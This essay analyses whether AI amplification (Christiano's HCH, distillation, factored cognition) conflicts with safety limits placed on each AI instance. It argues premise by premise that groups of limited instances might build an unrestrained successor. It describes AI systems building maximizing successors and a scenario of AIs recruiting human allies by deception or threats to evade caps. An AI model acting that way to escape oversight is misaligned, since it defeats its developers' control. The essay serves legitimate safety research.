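# If many weak AI instances add up to a strong one: amplification as an alignment method and the limits of restricting each instance

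## Two safety ideas that rely on weak AI systems

Amplification is a proposed way to get strong AI from weak AI. A person or a program puts many questions to a weaker system and organises the answers to do work that no single answer could do. Its supporters hope that the resulting group will be as trustworthy as its members. Another safety idea is to keep each running AI too weak to do serious harm, and above all too weak to build a more dangerous AI. Whether anyone can rely on both ideas at once depends on what weak systems can do together.

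### Models, instances and calls

A *model* is a large file of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, such as text, into an output. The file stays the same however many people use it. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own task. A *call* is a single request and its reply. An instance may end after one call or handle hundreds during a long task.

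*Where is the Mind* (2026), a philosophy paper on what would count as an individual AI mind, adopts David Chalmers's distinction between physical and virtual instances of a model. A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some stretch of time. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Virtual instances are the better unit to count, because one chip can serve several conversations at once and one conversation can move from chip to chip. They are also the natural unit to restrict, since a developer who allows "each AI" one hour and no internet access means to limit each job, whichever chips run it.

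The number of agents may differ from the number of instances. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, considers seventeen instances of the model Claude and proposes counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. Under that rule, the seventeen might be a single agent if they shared one goal.

Once a model exists, its owner can run more instances without training it again, though each still needs computation, memory and energy. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns against inferring capability from the number of copies, because parallel instances may not produce independent outputs or coordinate reliably.

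An AI system is *aligned* if it tries to do what its overseers intend. Alignment is separate from skill, because a system can try to do what its overseers intend and fail, or be very good at something they never wanted.

### Optimizing only so hard

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue a goal too hard. In a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips. After making them, it uses every resource it has to be certain that there are 1,000 and that its sensors are working. A *mild optimizer* would stop after making the paperclips. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and stops once it has done so.

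That is surprisingly hard to write down as a rule. Suppose the system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It still ranks a 0.9999 chance of success above a 0.999 chance, and it can always use more energy to raise the chance further. Its designers could instead have it accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, which would make it a *satisficer*. A satisficer may stop early, but the rule doesn't require it to, because a plan that turns everything within reach into pink cars also meets the 0.95 threshold.

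A year earlier, Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the MIRI agenda, had proposed a more exact rule called the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the idea, suggests basing these probabilities on how likely a human is to perform each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random.

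Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system draws up ten plans that a competent administrator might propose, all equally likely, and ranks them by how much it expects each to shorten the list. A maximizer picks the top plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.3 picks one of the top three at random. If the top plan is a trick, such as striking off every patient who misses a phone call, the maximizer adopts it every time and the quantilizer one time in three. With 1,000 plans and a random draw from the top 100, the quantilizer would adopt a single trick one time in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular one. However, the quantilizer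 also usually passes up the best plan when that plan is legitimate.

Everything then depends on the base distribution. Taylor et al. name as the main difficulty finding one from which a random draw is safe while a random draw from the top 1% is still likely to do the job. (Taylor also proved a ceiling on how much expected harm the selection can add.)

### Why a mild system might build an unrestrained one

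A *successor* is a new AI system that an existing AI system designs, trains or helps to build. Successors complicate mild optimization because building one that optimizes aggressively may be an easy way to complete a modest task.

Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2011 blog post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a maximizer can expect to do at least as well at any goal as a satisficer would. So if a self-improving satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its threshold, it may be simpler to rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the plan to the new version. A reader of the post gave a numerical example in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so she can expect (8 + 9)/2 =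 8.5, which is short of her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally has to become a maximizer to meet her target.

Other readers objected that this relies on a loose definition of satisficing. If the score stops rising at nine, Sally gains nothing from the change and is indifferent to it. That is true, but indifference is a weak safeguard. Arbital describes this as a stability problem, because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer. Banning self-modification would not solve the problem, since the maximizer can be a separate machine. One of Armstrong's commenters described a satisficer that builds a maximizing "minion" to gather resources, reaches its threshold, and leaves the minion running.

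The Arbital entry says that a clever enough person, too, would at some point get lazy and build an AI to do the work, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort. The entry would therefore not count building a second AI that optimizes hard as a mild plan, however little effort it takes, though building a second AI as mild as the first might qualify.

MIRI argued that a quantilizer can do better. Maximizing is a good way to satisfice, but handing the job to a maximizer is not a good way to quantilize if the base distribution treats that move as bizarre. *Embedded Agency*, however, argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be right, because the hospital's protection comes from the habits in the base distribution, not from a preference for mild successors. If no hospital administrator would ever propose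 commissioning an unrestrained AI, that plan is not among the ten and cannot be chosen. If administrators commission AI systems every week, it is on the list and may well rank near the top.

Those habits are changing. Willison (2026), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, includes a passage in which the AI company Anthropic expects its model Claude to find "compute multipliers", ways of getting more out of the same computation, entirely by itself. Work on a successor would hardly be unusual under a base distribution that copied AI engineers' daily work.

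Limited capabilities might keep an AI system mild even if its mildness alone cannot. Taylor et al. observed that many AI systems in 2016 were mild optimizers simply because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that this would become harder to rely on as systems improved. They also suggested using this limitation deliberately, by tuning a system's capabilities so that it can achieve only good-enough results, provided that it does not acquire more resources or outsource its computation to the world around it.

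Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a related proposal, in which developers build a powerful AI from algorithms they understand, watch it continuously and do not have it improve itself. The entry warns that intending to avoid self-improvement is not enough to prevent it. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently. An AI that cannot modify itself might likewise build tools from whatever it finds in its environment.

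A commenter on that entry doubted that successors deserve separate treatment. Once an AI is designing new AIs against its developers' wishes, they have already lost control of it, and the commenter didn't see what more they could lose. The commenter made an exception for AI progress fast enough that a successor could turn a local failure into a catastrophe, and a reply in the thread agreed that this was the scenario to worry about. The exception matters most for weak systems, because a weak AI that escapes control may do little damage with its own abilities but a great deal through the successors it builds.

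### Stunting, and what a limit leaves free

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already included this kind of limit in a list of control methods in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "stunting". John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, while too little lets the system overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, connects the second risk to self-improvement, since the AI has to be useful but unable to escape its makers' control by recursively improving itself.

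Restricting knowledge is also difficult because a sufficiently intelligent AI given only facts about peptide chemistry could still infer a good deal about the rest of the world from them. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether it helps to have many capabilities that can be limited separately. One listed skills, information, processing speed, memory, and input and output channels, and thought this variety makes a suitable combination of limits easier to find. Another thought that the more parts a mind has, the harder it is to restrict some and leave others alone. According to the notes, a restricted AI may also lose out to an unrestricted one as soon as somebody else is less careful, whatever limits are chosen.

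Bostrom's dilemma concerns a single system, but developers now run many instances of the same model. A *per-instance capability limit*, which restricts what any one instance can do, could still let many instances do more together than one could alone.

| What the limit restricts | Example of a rule | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Model strength | Only models below a set score on a programming test may run | The number of instances of a permitted model |
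| Training compute | No developer may spend more than a set number of operations on training | Computation for running the model afterwards |
| Runtime | Each instance stops after one hour | Total hours, if a new instance takes over from the last |
| Memory | Each instance loses its context when its job ends | Notes and files that outlast the instance |
| Tools | No instance may run code or use the internet | People who run the code and report back |
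| Knowledge | Training data leave out AI engineering | Documents that a user adds to the context |

Five hundred instances in a chain, each leaving notes for the next, can put 500 hours into a task without breaking the one-hour rule. Five hundred working in parallel can do the same amount of work in an hour, if the task allows it. A ban on tools is harder to get around by adding copies, because even a thousand instances without internet access can get nothing from the internet unless a person fetches it for them. But no rule in the table caps the number of copies, their combined runtime or the human help they receive.

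### Weak parts that add up

An earlier chapter of Bostrom's book calls what such a crowd could become a *collective superintelligence*. The reading group's *Superintelligence 5* summarises this as a system of smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that break into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. Extra members help less with other tasks. In the notes' example, a person who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit faster than one.

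*Amplification* aims to produce this effect deliberately. In a scheme that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed and formally defined, an orchestrator (a person, a program or another instance) splits a hard question into easier ones, sends each to a separate call of a weak system and combines the answers. Developers can then train a new model to imitate the whole group using less compute, which is called *distillation*, and start the next round from that model. *Factored cognition* means solving a complex task by splitting it into self-contained pieces and giving each to a worker who sees little or nothing of the rest. For example, to check a contract of 200 clauses for contradictions, an orchestrator could send out every pair of clauses, 19,900 in all, and ask each worker whether the two conflict. Because no worker reads the whole contract, this method would miss a contradiction that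 appears only when three clauses are combined. Much of the dispute about factored cognition is over whether better ways of splitting a task can always catch such cases.

*when to use quantilization*, a later essay on Taylor's proposal, counts factored cognition among the projects that imitate human reasoning. It argues that such projects can produce AI that does what humans do, only faster, but not AI that thinks better than humans. This limit offers little reassurance about the successors such AI might build, because humans built the existing AI systems with human-quality thinking and enough time.

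The two ideas depend on opposite properties of the same weak systems. Amplification works only if many instances, organised well, can do what no single instance can. Limiting each instance protects people only if many instances still cannot do the dangerous thing, however anyone organises them. For example, if an instance runs for an hour and cannot design a successor in that time, the limit helps only if 500 instances cannot design one together. A developer could have both if useful tasks can be split into small pieces but building a successor cannot. However, large teams of people already build AI models, with each member doing a small part of the work, which suggests that building a successor can be split too.

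## What amplification claims, and what would block it

The claim that weak systems add up to a strong one must be exact to be falsifiable. Paul Christiano stated it exactly in *Capability amplification* (2016, reposted in 2019), an essay about how to specify what a powerful AI system should do. Imitating people is too modest an aim, since the system should improve on human abilities, and writing out everything people want would be an enormous project. So Christiano left "good" undefined and asked for a procedure that turns any policy into a better one.

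### One step of amplification

A *policy* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as a question-answering program. The amplification of a weak policy A, written A⁺, is whatever a person can produce before a deadline with free use of A and any other tools at hand. The person may start any number of copies of A and let them consult one another. In Christiano's standard case, A runs in one second and the person has a day. A⁺ is therefore far slower and uses far more resources than A, but it only has to be better than A.

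His example shortens the deadline to twenty seconds. The person must say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, which A doesn't know when asked directly. The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. A second call gives 360 grams per litre for salt, and a third gives 2 kilograms per litre for sugar. The person compares the two figures (2,000 / 360 is about 5.6) and gives A⁺'s answer, that sugar is about six times more soluble.

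A already had both figures but no plan for using them. The plan came partly from A's first reply and partly from the person. If A had lacked the figure for sugar, rearranging these three calls would not have helped, and the person would have needed another source, such as a jug and a kitchen scale.

Christiano sketched several ways to organise the copies. In the simplest, one copy writes a hint for another. In the next, a leader starts more copies and questions them, and then every copy may do the same. In the most general scheme, the copies also share a large external memory and run programs on it.

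### Reachability and obstructions

To describe what many steps can achieve, Christiano fixes a class of policies that developers can run efficiently, for instance everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some policy B in the class is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. So there is a chain from A to C in which the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy. (Christiano wrote that each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, pointed out that this would also admit policies that nobody can rank against each other.)

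The chain needs an efficient policy between amplification steps because otherwise the number of calls multiplies. If each step makes 1,000 calls, two steps stacked directly make a million. If a fast policy B can stand in for A⁺, the second step makes only 1,000 calls to B.

An *obstruction* is a line dividing the class into a lower and an upper part, such that amplifying a policy from the lower part never gives anything at least as good as a policy from the upper part. A policy C is unreachable from a policy A exactly when some obstruction has A below the line and C above it. If there is such an obstruction, a chain from A to C would need a link that crosses the line, which the definition rules out. Conversely, if C is not reachable from A, we can put A and everything reachable from A below the line and the rest of the class above it. This line is an obstruction because if amplifying a policy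 below it could match another policy, that other policy would also be reachable from A, and so would already be below the line.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, found a weakness in the definition. A worse policy may respond better to amplification than a better one, so the right next policy in the chain may seem to lead away from the goal. The definition establishes that a chain exists but provides no way to find it. This is a serious problem for someone trying to build a strong system this way, but it offers less reassurance to someone who hopes no such chain will ever be found.

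### The limit of repeated amplification

Christiano starts from the empty policy, ∅, which does nothing. ∅⁺ is what a person can do alone in a day. ∅⁺⁺ is what the person can do in a day while delegating to copies of ∅⁺, and each later round adds another layer of delegation. He argues that, under mild assumptions, the sequence settles on a fixed point, Ω, which further rounds don't change. Nobody could compute Ω, but if it can't do a task, no number of rounds will produce a policy that can.

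Ω closely resembles an arrangement Christiano described earlier that year in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016, reposted in 2018). In it, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a simulated Hugh, who can consult another, and so on. The name HCH is also recursive, since it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Readers asked how this process ends. Nobody does any work if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, but if each Hugh answers the easy questions himself and splits the hard ones into easier ones, the answers can be passed back up. Even so, more than one arrangement may fit the definition. One reader, cousin_it, imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

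The same reader asked what a finite version could do if it had ten levels and each person thought for one day and sent ten questions to the level below. That adds up to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also send each other pointers to stored work, though he said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

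### Two possible obstructions

That reply is close to an obstruction that Christiano had suggested himself. Suppose a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each worker works for only one day and none has encountered calculus. The obvious plans all need at least one worker who understands the theory, and perhaps no sequence of lessons can teach it in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many workers, who must somehow still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

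In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu considers a similar case, in which people who know no calculus have to design a rocket. Zhu distinguishes *weak HCH*, in which the simulated people only pass questions down and answers up, from *strong HCH*, in which they also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Weak HCH would struggle to design the rocket. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory while the people act as workers for a larger system, like ants in a colony, though Zhu was unsure about the details. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, raised the same difficulty in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), using the example of workers who have a day to learn algebra and must together invent an advanced optimization method.

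Nobody has proved that the textbook task is an obstruction, though no one knows how to split it. The history of physics doesn't settle whether it can be split, because physicists had years to learn what their predecessors knew.

Christiano's other example does come with a proof. Suppose his brain encodes a random function *f*, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value is to read him the string, one bit per second, and hear his answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can ask him about a string longer than N bits. The policies below the line are those that need only the values of *f* on strings of at most N bits. Amplifying such a policy adds N more seconds of Christiano's help, which can only supply values for strings within that length, so the result is still below the line. If the procedure lasts one day, N is 86,400, and no number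 of copies can learn the value for a string of 86,401 bits.

How much this matters depends on what *f* encodes. If it holds meaningless bits, any other bits would do as well. Christiano thought the loss would be tolerable if *f* holds facts about his values, because an AI system could know that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control, and learn the finer points later. The loss is a problem if *f* holds information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without *f* might lose out to a competitor that has it.

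### A threshold for composition

Some workers may be so limited that no number of them would be enough. Zhu reports that Christiano puts chimpanzees below such a *universality threshold* and most humans past some level of intelligence above it. A reasoner above the threshold can reach arbitrarily complex conclusions if it thinks long enough.

To make this plausible, Zhu considers a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic and sets out to prove Fermat's last theorem. If someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower, the person with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. But this assumes that the slower thinker only needs more time at each step. Anyone who believes that the threshold lies at an IQ of 130 would reject that assumption for the step from 140 to 120.

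Shah's comment on the 2016 essay shows why there has to be some threshold. Christiano had argued that improving a given policy should be easier than building a good one from nothing. Shah answered that if people could efficiently amplify any weak policy, they could start with a randomly initialized neural network, repeat the step, and solve the whole problem. Starting with a weak policy therefore doesn't by itself make the task easier. Shah put more hope in Christiano's generous allowance of time and computation, and in starting from something much stronger, such as a human who works on short inputs for a short time.

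Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that even an untrained language model with random weights can run any algorithm, if it is above a certain size and something chains its outputs together. They took a universal computer with 1,857 rewriting rules, most of which turn two symbols into one. They then trained a codebook that translates those symbols into inputs for the untrained model, which carried out every rule correctly. The computer's working memory was a string of text that could grow far beyond what the model reads at one time. They say training a language model adds "programmability", which makes it easier to find an input that produces the desired computation.

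So a threshold defined by computing power would exclude hardly anything. Amplification depends on whether the group, including whoever organises it, can work out which steps to take. In the solubility example, the person worked out most of the steps.

A similar result applies to limits on the length of an instance's context. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied a model that can pause, hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself, and receive only the copy's answer. They proved that contexts of size proportional to S are enough to solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time exponential in S. A model that keeps all its reasoning in one context would need a context exponential in S. They also trained a small model to evaluate 4×4 Go positions in this way, and it handled longer searches than models that worked in a single context.

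Despite this saving, the chain of paused copies can become exponentially long, and something outside the active context has to store it. The total running time can grow further still if copies repeat each other's work. Each context must also be large enough for the input that its copy has to read. With only one level of delegation, the method is no more powerful than a single model that keeps summarising its own notes. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable way to split the problem exists, so somebody still has to find it.

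### Distillation and the 2018 experiments

Distillation reduces the computation that all these layers require. Christiano describes it as a search for the next link in the chain, a fast policy that the slow A⁺ can match or beat. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the simplest version, which relies on imitation alone, "imitative amplification". Zhu compares a round of amplification and distillation to two steps forward and one step back, because the new model should be stronger than A but weaker than A⁺.

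*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tried the method on small problems. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method assumes that a person can divide a task into clearly smaller parts and can do very small instances of it directly. For example, someone defending a computer network might separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. The smallest tasks would include deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

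The experiments used five puzzles instead, and a hand-written algorithm, H, played the person's part.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* shuffles of the same kind? | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Ask for the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
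| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is *x* from *y*? | Ask for the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

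The shuffle example shows how distillation reduces the work. To find where an item lands after 12 shuffles, H asks where it lands after six, and then where an item in that position lands after six more. If H had to keep splitting those questions into single shuffles, H would need 12 lookups, as many as without splitting. Once a trained model can answer questions about six shuffles directly, H needs only two calls.

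The model, X, began with random answers, so at first H could get nothing useful from it. X learned to copy the few answers that H could give without help. H could then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learned those answers too. A second model learned to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, so the researchers needed to call H less often.

X learned all five puzzles. It learned at most modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification used only the thousands of calls to H shown in the table. Accuracy fell somewhat at each level because each answer requires several correct answers from the level below.

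These results show that the training loop can work when a good way to split the task is already known. They could not have revealed an obstruction, because the researchers chose puzzles that H could split. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real tasks, a question the research organisation Ought went on to study. X's random start doesn't contradict Shah either, because H supplied every split.

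Language models can now do some of the splitting themselves. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models examine a long input through a programming environment and call themselves on shorter pieces of it. Their performance on long inputs held up better than when the same models worked directly, and these calls helped most when the input was dense with relevant information.

### A limit as an obstruction

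Christiano discussed obstructions as problems that alignment researchers should look for and try to overcome. He did not apply the idea to safety limits on instances, but the definitions have a consequence for those limits.

Let A be the best policy that a single instance can carry out under some limit. The limit stops one instance from building an unrestrained successor if A cannot build one. It stops groups only if amplification starting from A cannot reach any policy that can. A policy is unreachable from A exactly when an obstruction separates the two, so the limit works against groups only if an obstruction separates A from every policy that can build the successor. Without one, some chain of amplifications leads from the limited instances to a policy that can build it.

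A ban on training new models would not by itself create an obstruction. Wherever the chain uses a distilled model, a group can instead use the team that the model would have imitated. Three rounds of 1,000 calls each then become a billion calls, which may well be too many to run, but the behaviour is the same.

The amount of work required can still be an obstruction, because obstructions are always relative to a procedure. Christiano's A⁺ has a deadline, a person and a set of tools, and changing any of these can move the obstruction. A tree that takes three million years of work is out of reach for most groups today, but might be feasible for a company with enough fast instances. Amplification therefore needs only one practical procedure that gets past the obstruction, so establishing a limit means ruling out every such procedure.

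Some limits could do this better than others. Withholding information resembles the random function, and it can create a true obstruction if the group cannot obtain or rediscover what is missing. But most knowledge of AI engineering is not random, and a group might work some of it out. A cap on context is weaker. By the theorem of Yang and colleagues, copies with small contexts can together solve problems whose computing time is exponential in the size of one context, if each context can hold its input and the group has outside storage and enough time. The theorem does not cover longer computations. A cap on runtime resembles the one-day limit in the textbook example, and whether it blocks anything depends on whether understanding can be spread over many short-lived workers.

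The hope behind amplification is that there are no obstructions. Christiano's ideal was that every policy in the class would be reachable from the empty one, which would include any policy that can build a dangerous successor. Zhu describes a plan in which developers start with a question-answering system and restrict it, for example by limiting how long it can reflect, so that it is too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer would miss. They then amplify and distil it into systems of "arbitrarily high capabilities". The restriction protects people at the start, but after that they depend on the later systems staying aligned.

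A developer who wants to rely on both ideas at once needs an obstruction that lets amplification reach the valuable tasks but not the dangerous one. Christiano's two candidates depend on what a person can convey or come to understand in a day, and neither is obviously connected to how dangerous a task is.

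## The argument that limits on each instance protect little, premise by premise

Without such an obstruction, limits on each instance may protect very little. That conclusion needs five separate premises, however, and the success of amplification would support some of them much better than others. Let the dangerous task be building a successor stronger than the limit allows. The argument then runs as follows:

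1. Splitting: the task divides into parts that each fit within the limit.
2. Correction: the group can catch or outvote the mistakes its members make.
3. Organisation: a person, a program or an instance can work out the split and join the results.
4. Cost: somebody can afford the whole effort.
5. Gaps: the limit does not bind the number of instances, their total runtime, their shared memory or the help they get from people.

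If all five premises are true, a group can build the successor while every instance in it obeys the limit. The premises cover what a group could do, not whether anyone will have it try. That is a fair test of the limit, because people adopt safety limits in case a person or an AI system does try. The limit would still protect a little, since it makes the work slower and easier to notice. Five hundred instances have to exchange messages that an overseer might read, and a single instance that escapes stays weak until it can start copies or find others.

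Several writers have stated parts of this argument, beginning with Bostrom on collective superintelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, wrote that people should ask both how intelligent each AI agent is and what a large group of them can do together. Humans took over the world from the chimpanzees because millions of them built up a shared culture over many generations, though no single human was clever enough to do it alone. Ngo expected the question of what a group can do to arise even if a developer trains only one system, because the developer will want to copy it and let the copies share what they learn.

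Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AI systems no more capable than people could be dangerous because of their numbers and resources. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, warns that tests of individual agents may miss an intelligence that emerges from their interactions. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) shows that testing models one at a time is inadequate, because people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone.

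Ngo and Karnofsky both described AI systems that are each at least about as capable as a person, so their arguments rest mostly on how many systems there are. The argument that limits on each instance protect little also requires that many weaker instances can together match a strong one.

### Does the task split?

The further amplification succeeded, the more we would learn about whether tasks can be split. If amplified groups became excellent at checking contracts, we would know that contract checking can be split, but not much about whether AI research can be. If they reached Christiano's ideal of full reachability, the premise would follow directly. Results between these extremes are stronger evidence for the premise when the tasks are varied and some resemble engineering.

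Parts of the work of building a successor can clearly be divided among instances. They can separately clean data, write and test pieces of code, or try out 300 settings for a training run. Other parts look harder to divide. When a training run goes wrong, the cause may lie in the data, the code or the hardware, or in how two of them interact, and an engineer who knows only one of them may never find it. Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was of this kind, where a group must work with concepts slightly too complicated for any one member to understand. He added that the usual ways of collaborating mostly don't address it. Ngo likewise expected a human with a brain twice the normal size to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because evolution would have fitted the larger brain's parts to each other.

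But the parts only have to be as small as the limit requires. Factored cognition researchers keep the pieces small on purpose, whereas a group trying to build a successor can make each piece as large as the rules allow. An instance with eight hours and access to all the code, data and logs might find the fault in the training run without splitting the problem. A task that doesn't divide into ten-minute pieces may well divide into eight-hour pieces, so this premise is easier to satisfy when the limit is looser.

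### Catching mistakes

Suppose building a successor takes 500 steps, each of which an instance gets right 99% of the time. If every step has to be right and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%. Voting among copies raises that chance only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

In his replies to Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano expected imperfect imitations of people to "mess up all over the place" and relied on amplification to make a competent group out of them. So if amplification works, its groups can correct their members' mistakes, at least on the tasks where it works.

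Whether this carries over to other tasks depends on how easy the mistakes are to detect. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two ways of learning the board game Go. The program AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, trains a network to predict what the search finds, and then searches again with the better network. The results of its games show whether it is improving. The second method starts with a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and trains another network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 rounds. Without an outside measure of how good the moves are, this process can only arrive at the moves the original network would eventually have settled on, so further rounds don't help if those moves are mediocre.

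Someone building a successor model has a test something like AlphaGo's score, because they can run the new model on hard problems and see whether it solves more than the old one. The test is imperfect, since a model can do well on the chosen problems and badly elsewhere, and improvements found on small models sometimes disappear in large ones. But it is much clearer than any test of whether advice served a person's real interests. A group of instances might therefore be able to correct its mistakes when building a successor, even if amplification had failed at its intended purpose for lack of a good test.

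### Who organises the work?

If amplification succeeds in Christiano's form, it shows that a person can organise the work of weak instances. That is enough for the argument when the danger comes from people, such as a company that wants a successor despite the rules. But if the danger comes from instances acting without people, the argument also needs an instance that can plan how to split the task, and planning may be the one part of the task that doesn't fit within the limit.

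A fixed procedure can take over some of the planning. Ngo observes that a group's norms help solve its problems, just as the format of a debate can make it easier to see which claims are sound. He also thinks a group can redesign its own structure more easily than a single AI can rearrange its modules, although the modules probably work together more efficiently. In the 2018 puzzle experiments, a hand-written algorithm split all the problems at first. Nobody has written such an algorithm for the whole of AI research, but if someone does, every group can use it, and limiting each instance's strength will not stop people from sharing it.

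The plan for dividing the work also has to change, because researchers usually discover what their problem is only after working on it for a while. Workers who each see one question and then stop can't revise the plan unless somebody collects what they learned. Christiano wrote that amplifying human workers is "in some sense" the general problem of organising human collaboration. A general solution would strongly support the premise, but if researchers had to design a new split by hand for each task, their success would establish it only for those tasks.

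### What the work costs

Christiano's definition of amplification allows a huge amount of computation. But anyone who uses amplification to build AI in practice must compete with developers who don't. Given that competition, Christiano called a millionfold slowdown unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky would have tolerated a slowdown closer to twentyfold.

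If amplification meets the competitive standard, that would show that groups can be affordable, at least on similar tasks. Success only at enormous cost would leave the question of affordability open. But the standard for the dangerous task may be looser. Suppose an unrestricted AI could design a successor using $1 million of computation, and a group of limited instances would need a thousand times as much. Nobody would pay a thousand times as much for everyday AI services, but a government or a very large company might pay $1 billion once if it expected to own the strongest AI in the world afterwards.

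The money must pay for training as well as thinking. Training a successor takes a large number of chips, however brilliant its design. A group without access to that many chips has to get them from someone else.

Whoever trained the existing model probably already has the computing power to run many copies of it. Cold Takes estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earned any money to rent more hardware. The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and takes far more computing power to train than to run. There would be fewer copies if each one needed more computation, but even a thousandth of the estimate would be several hundred thousand full-time researchers.

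*How large of an army could you make* suggests that the first human-level AI might be "a bureaucracy of tiny models" trained to delegate to each other. Running it might take so much computation that it would not be worth selling at first, though its developer could already experiment with it. High costs would then delay its spread through the economy but not its use in the laboratory, where someone would be most likely to build a successor.

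### What the limit leaves free

The last premise depends on how the rule is worded and enforced, not on whether amplification succeeds. A developer can make the premise false by also capping what whole groups may do, but Cold Takes describes how a group might get around such caps. AI systems could recruit human allies through promises, threats or deception, and the allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might not recognise what was running on those servers.

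That scenario requires AI systems that try to evade control and are good at persuading people. The gap is easier to exploit when a person is in charge from the start, because the owner of the computers can start more instances, keep their notes, and run the experiments that the instances aren't allowed to run.

### Why danger may need less than alignment

Success on one kind of task does not prove success on the other, so amplification working and limits on each instance failing do not guarantee each other. Several differences between the tasks also weaken the case for limits.

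John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that factored cognition must be general if it is to be the main way to align AI. Some work splits very well, such as work on an assembly line, but people who rely mainly on factoring must split every subproblem that comes up, and then their subproblems. A single subproblem that they can't split without losing something crucial may spoil the whole effort. For example, if aligning a system involves 200 subproblems, and each has an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them do is only about 13%.

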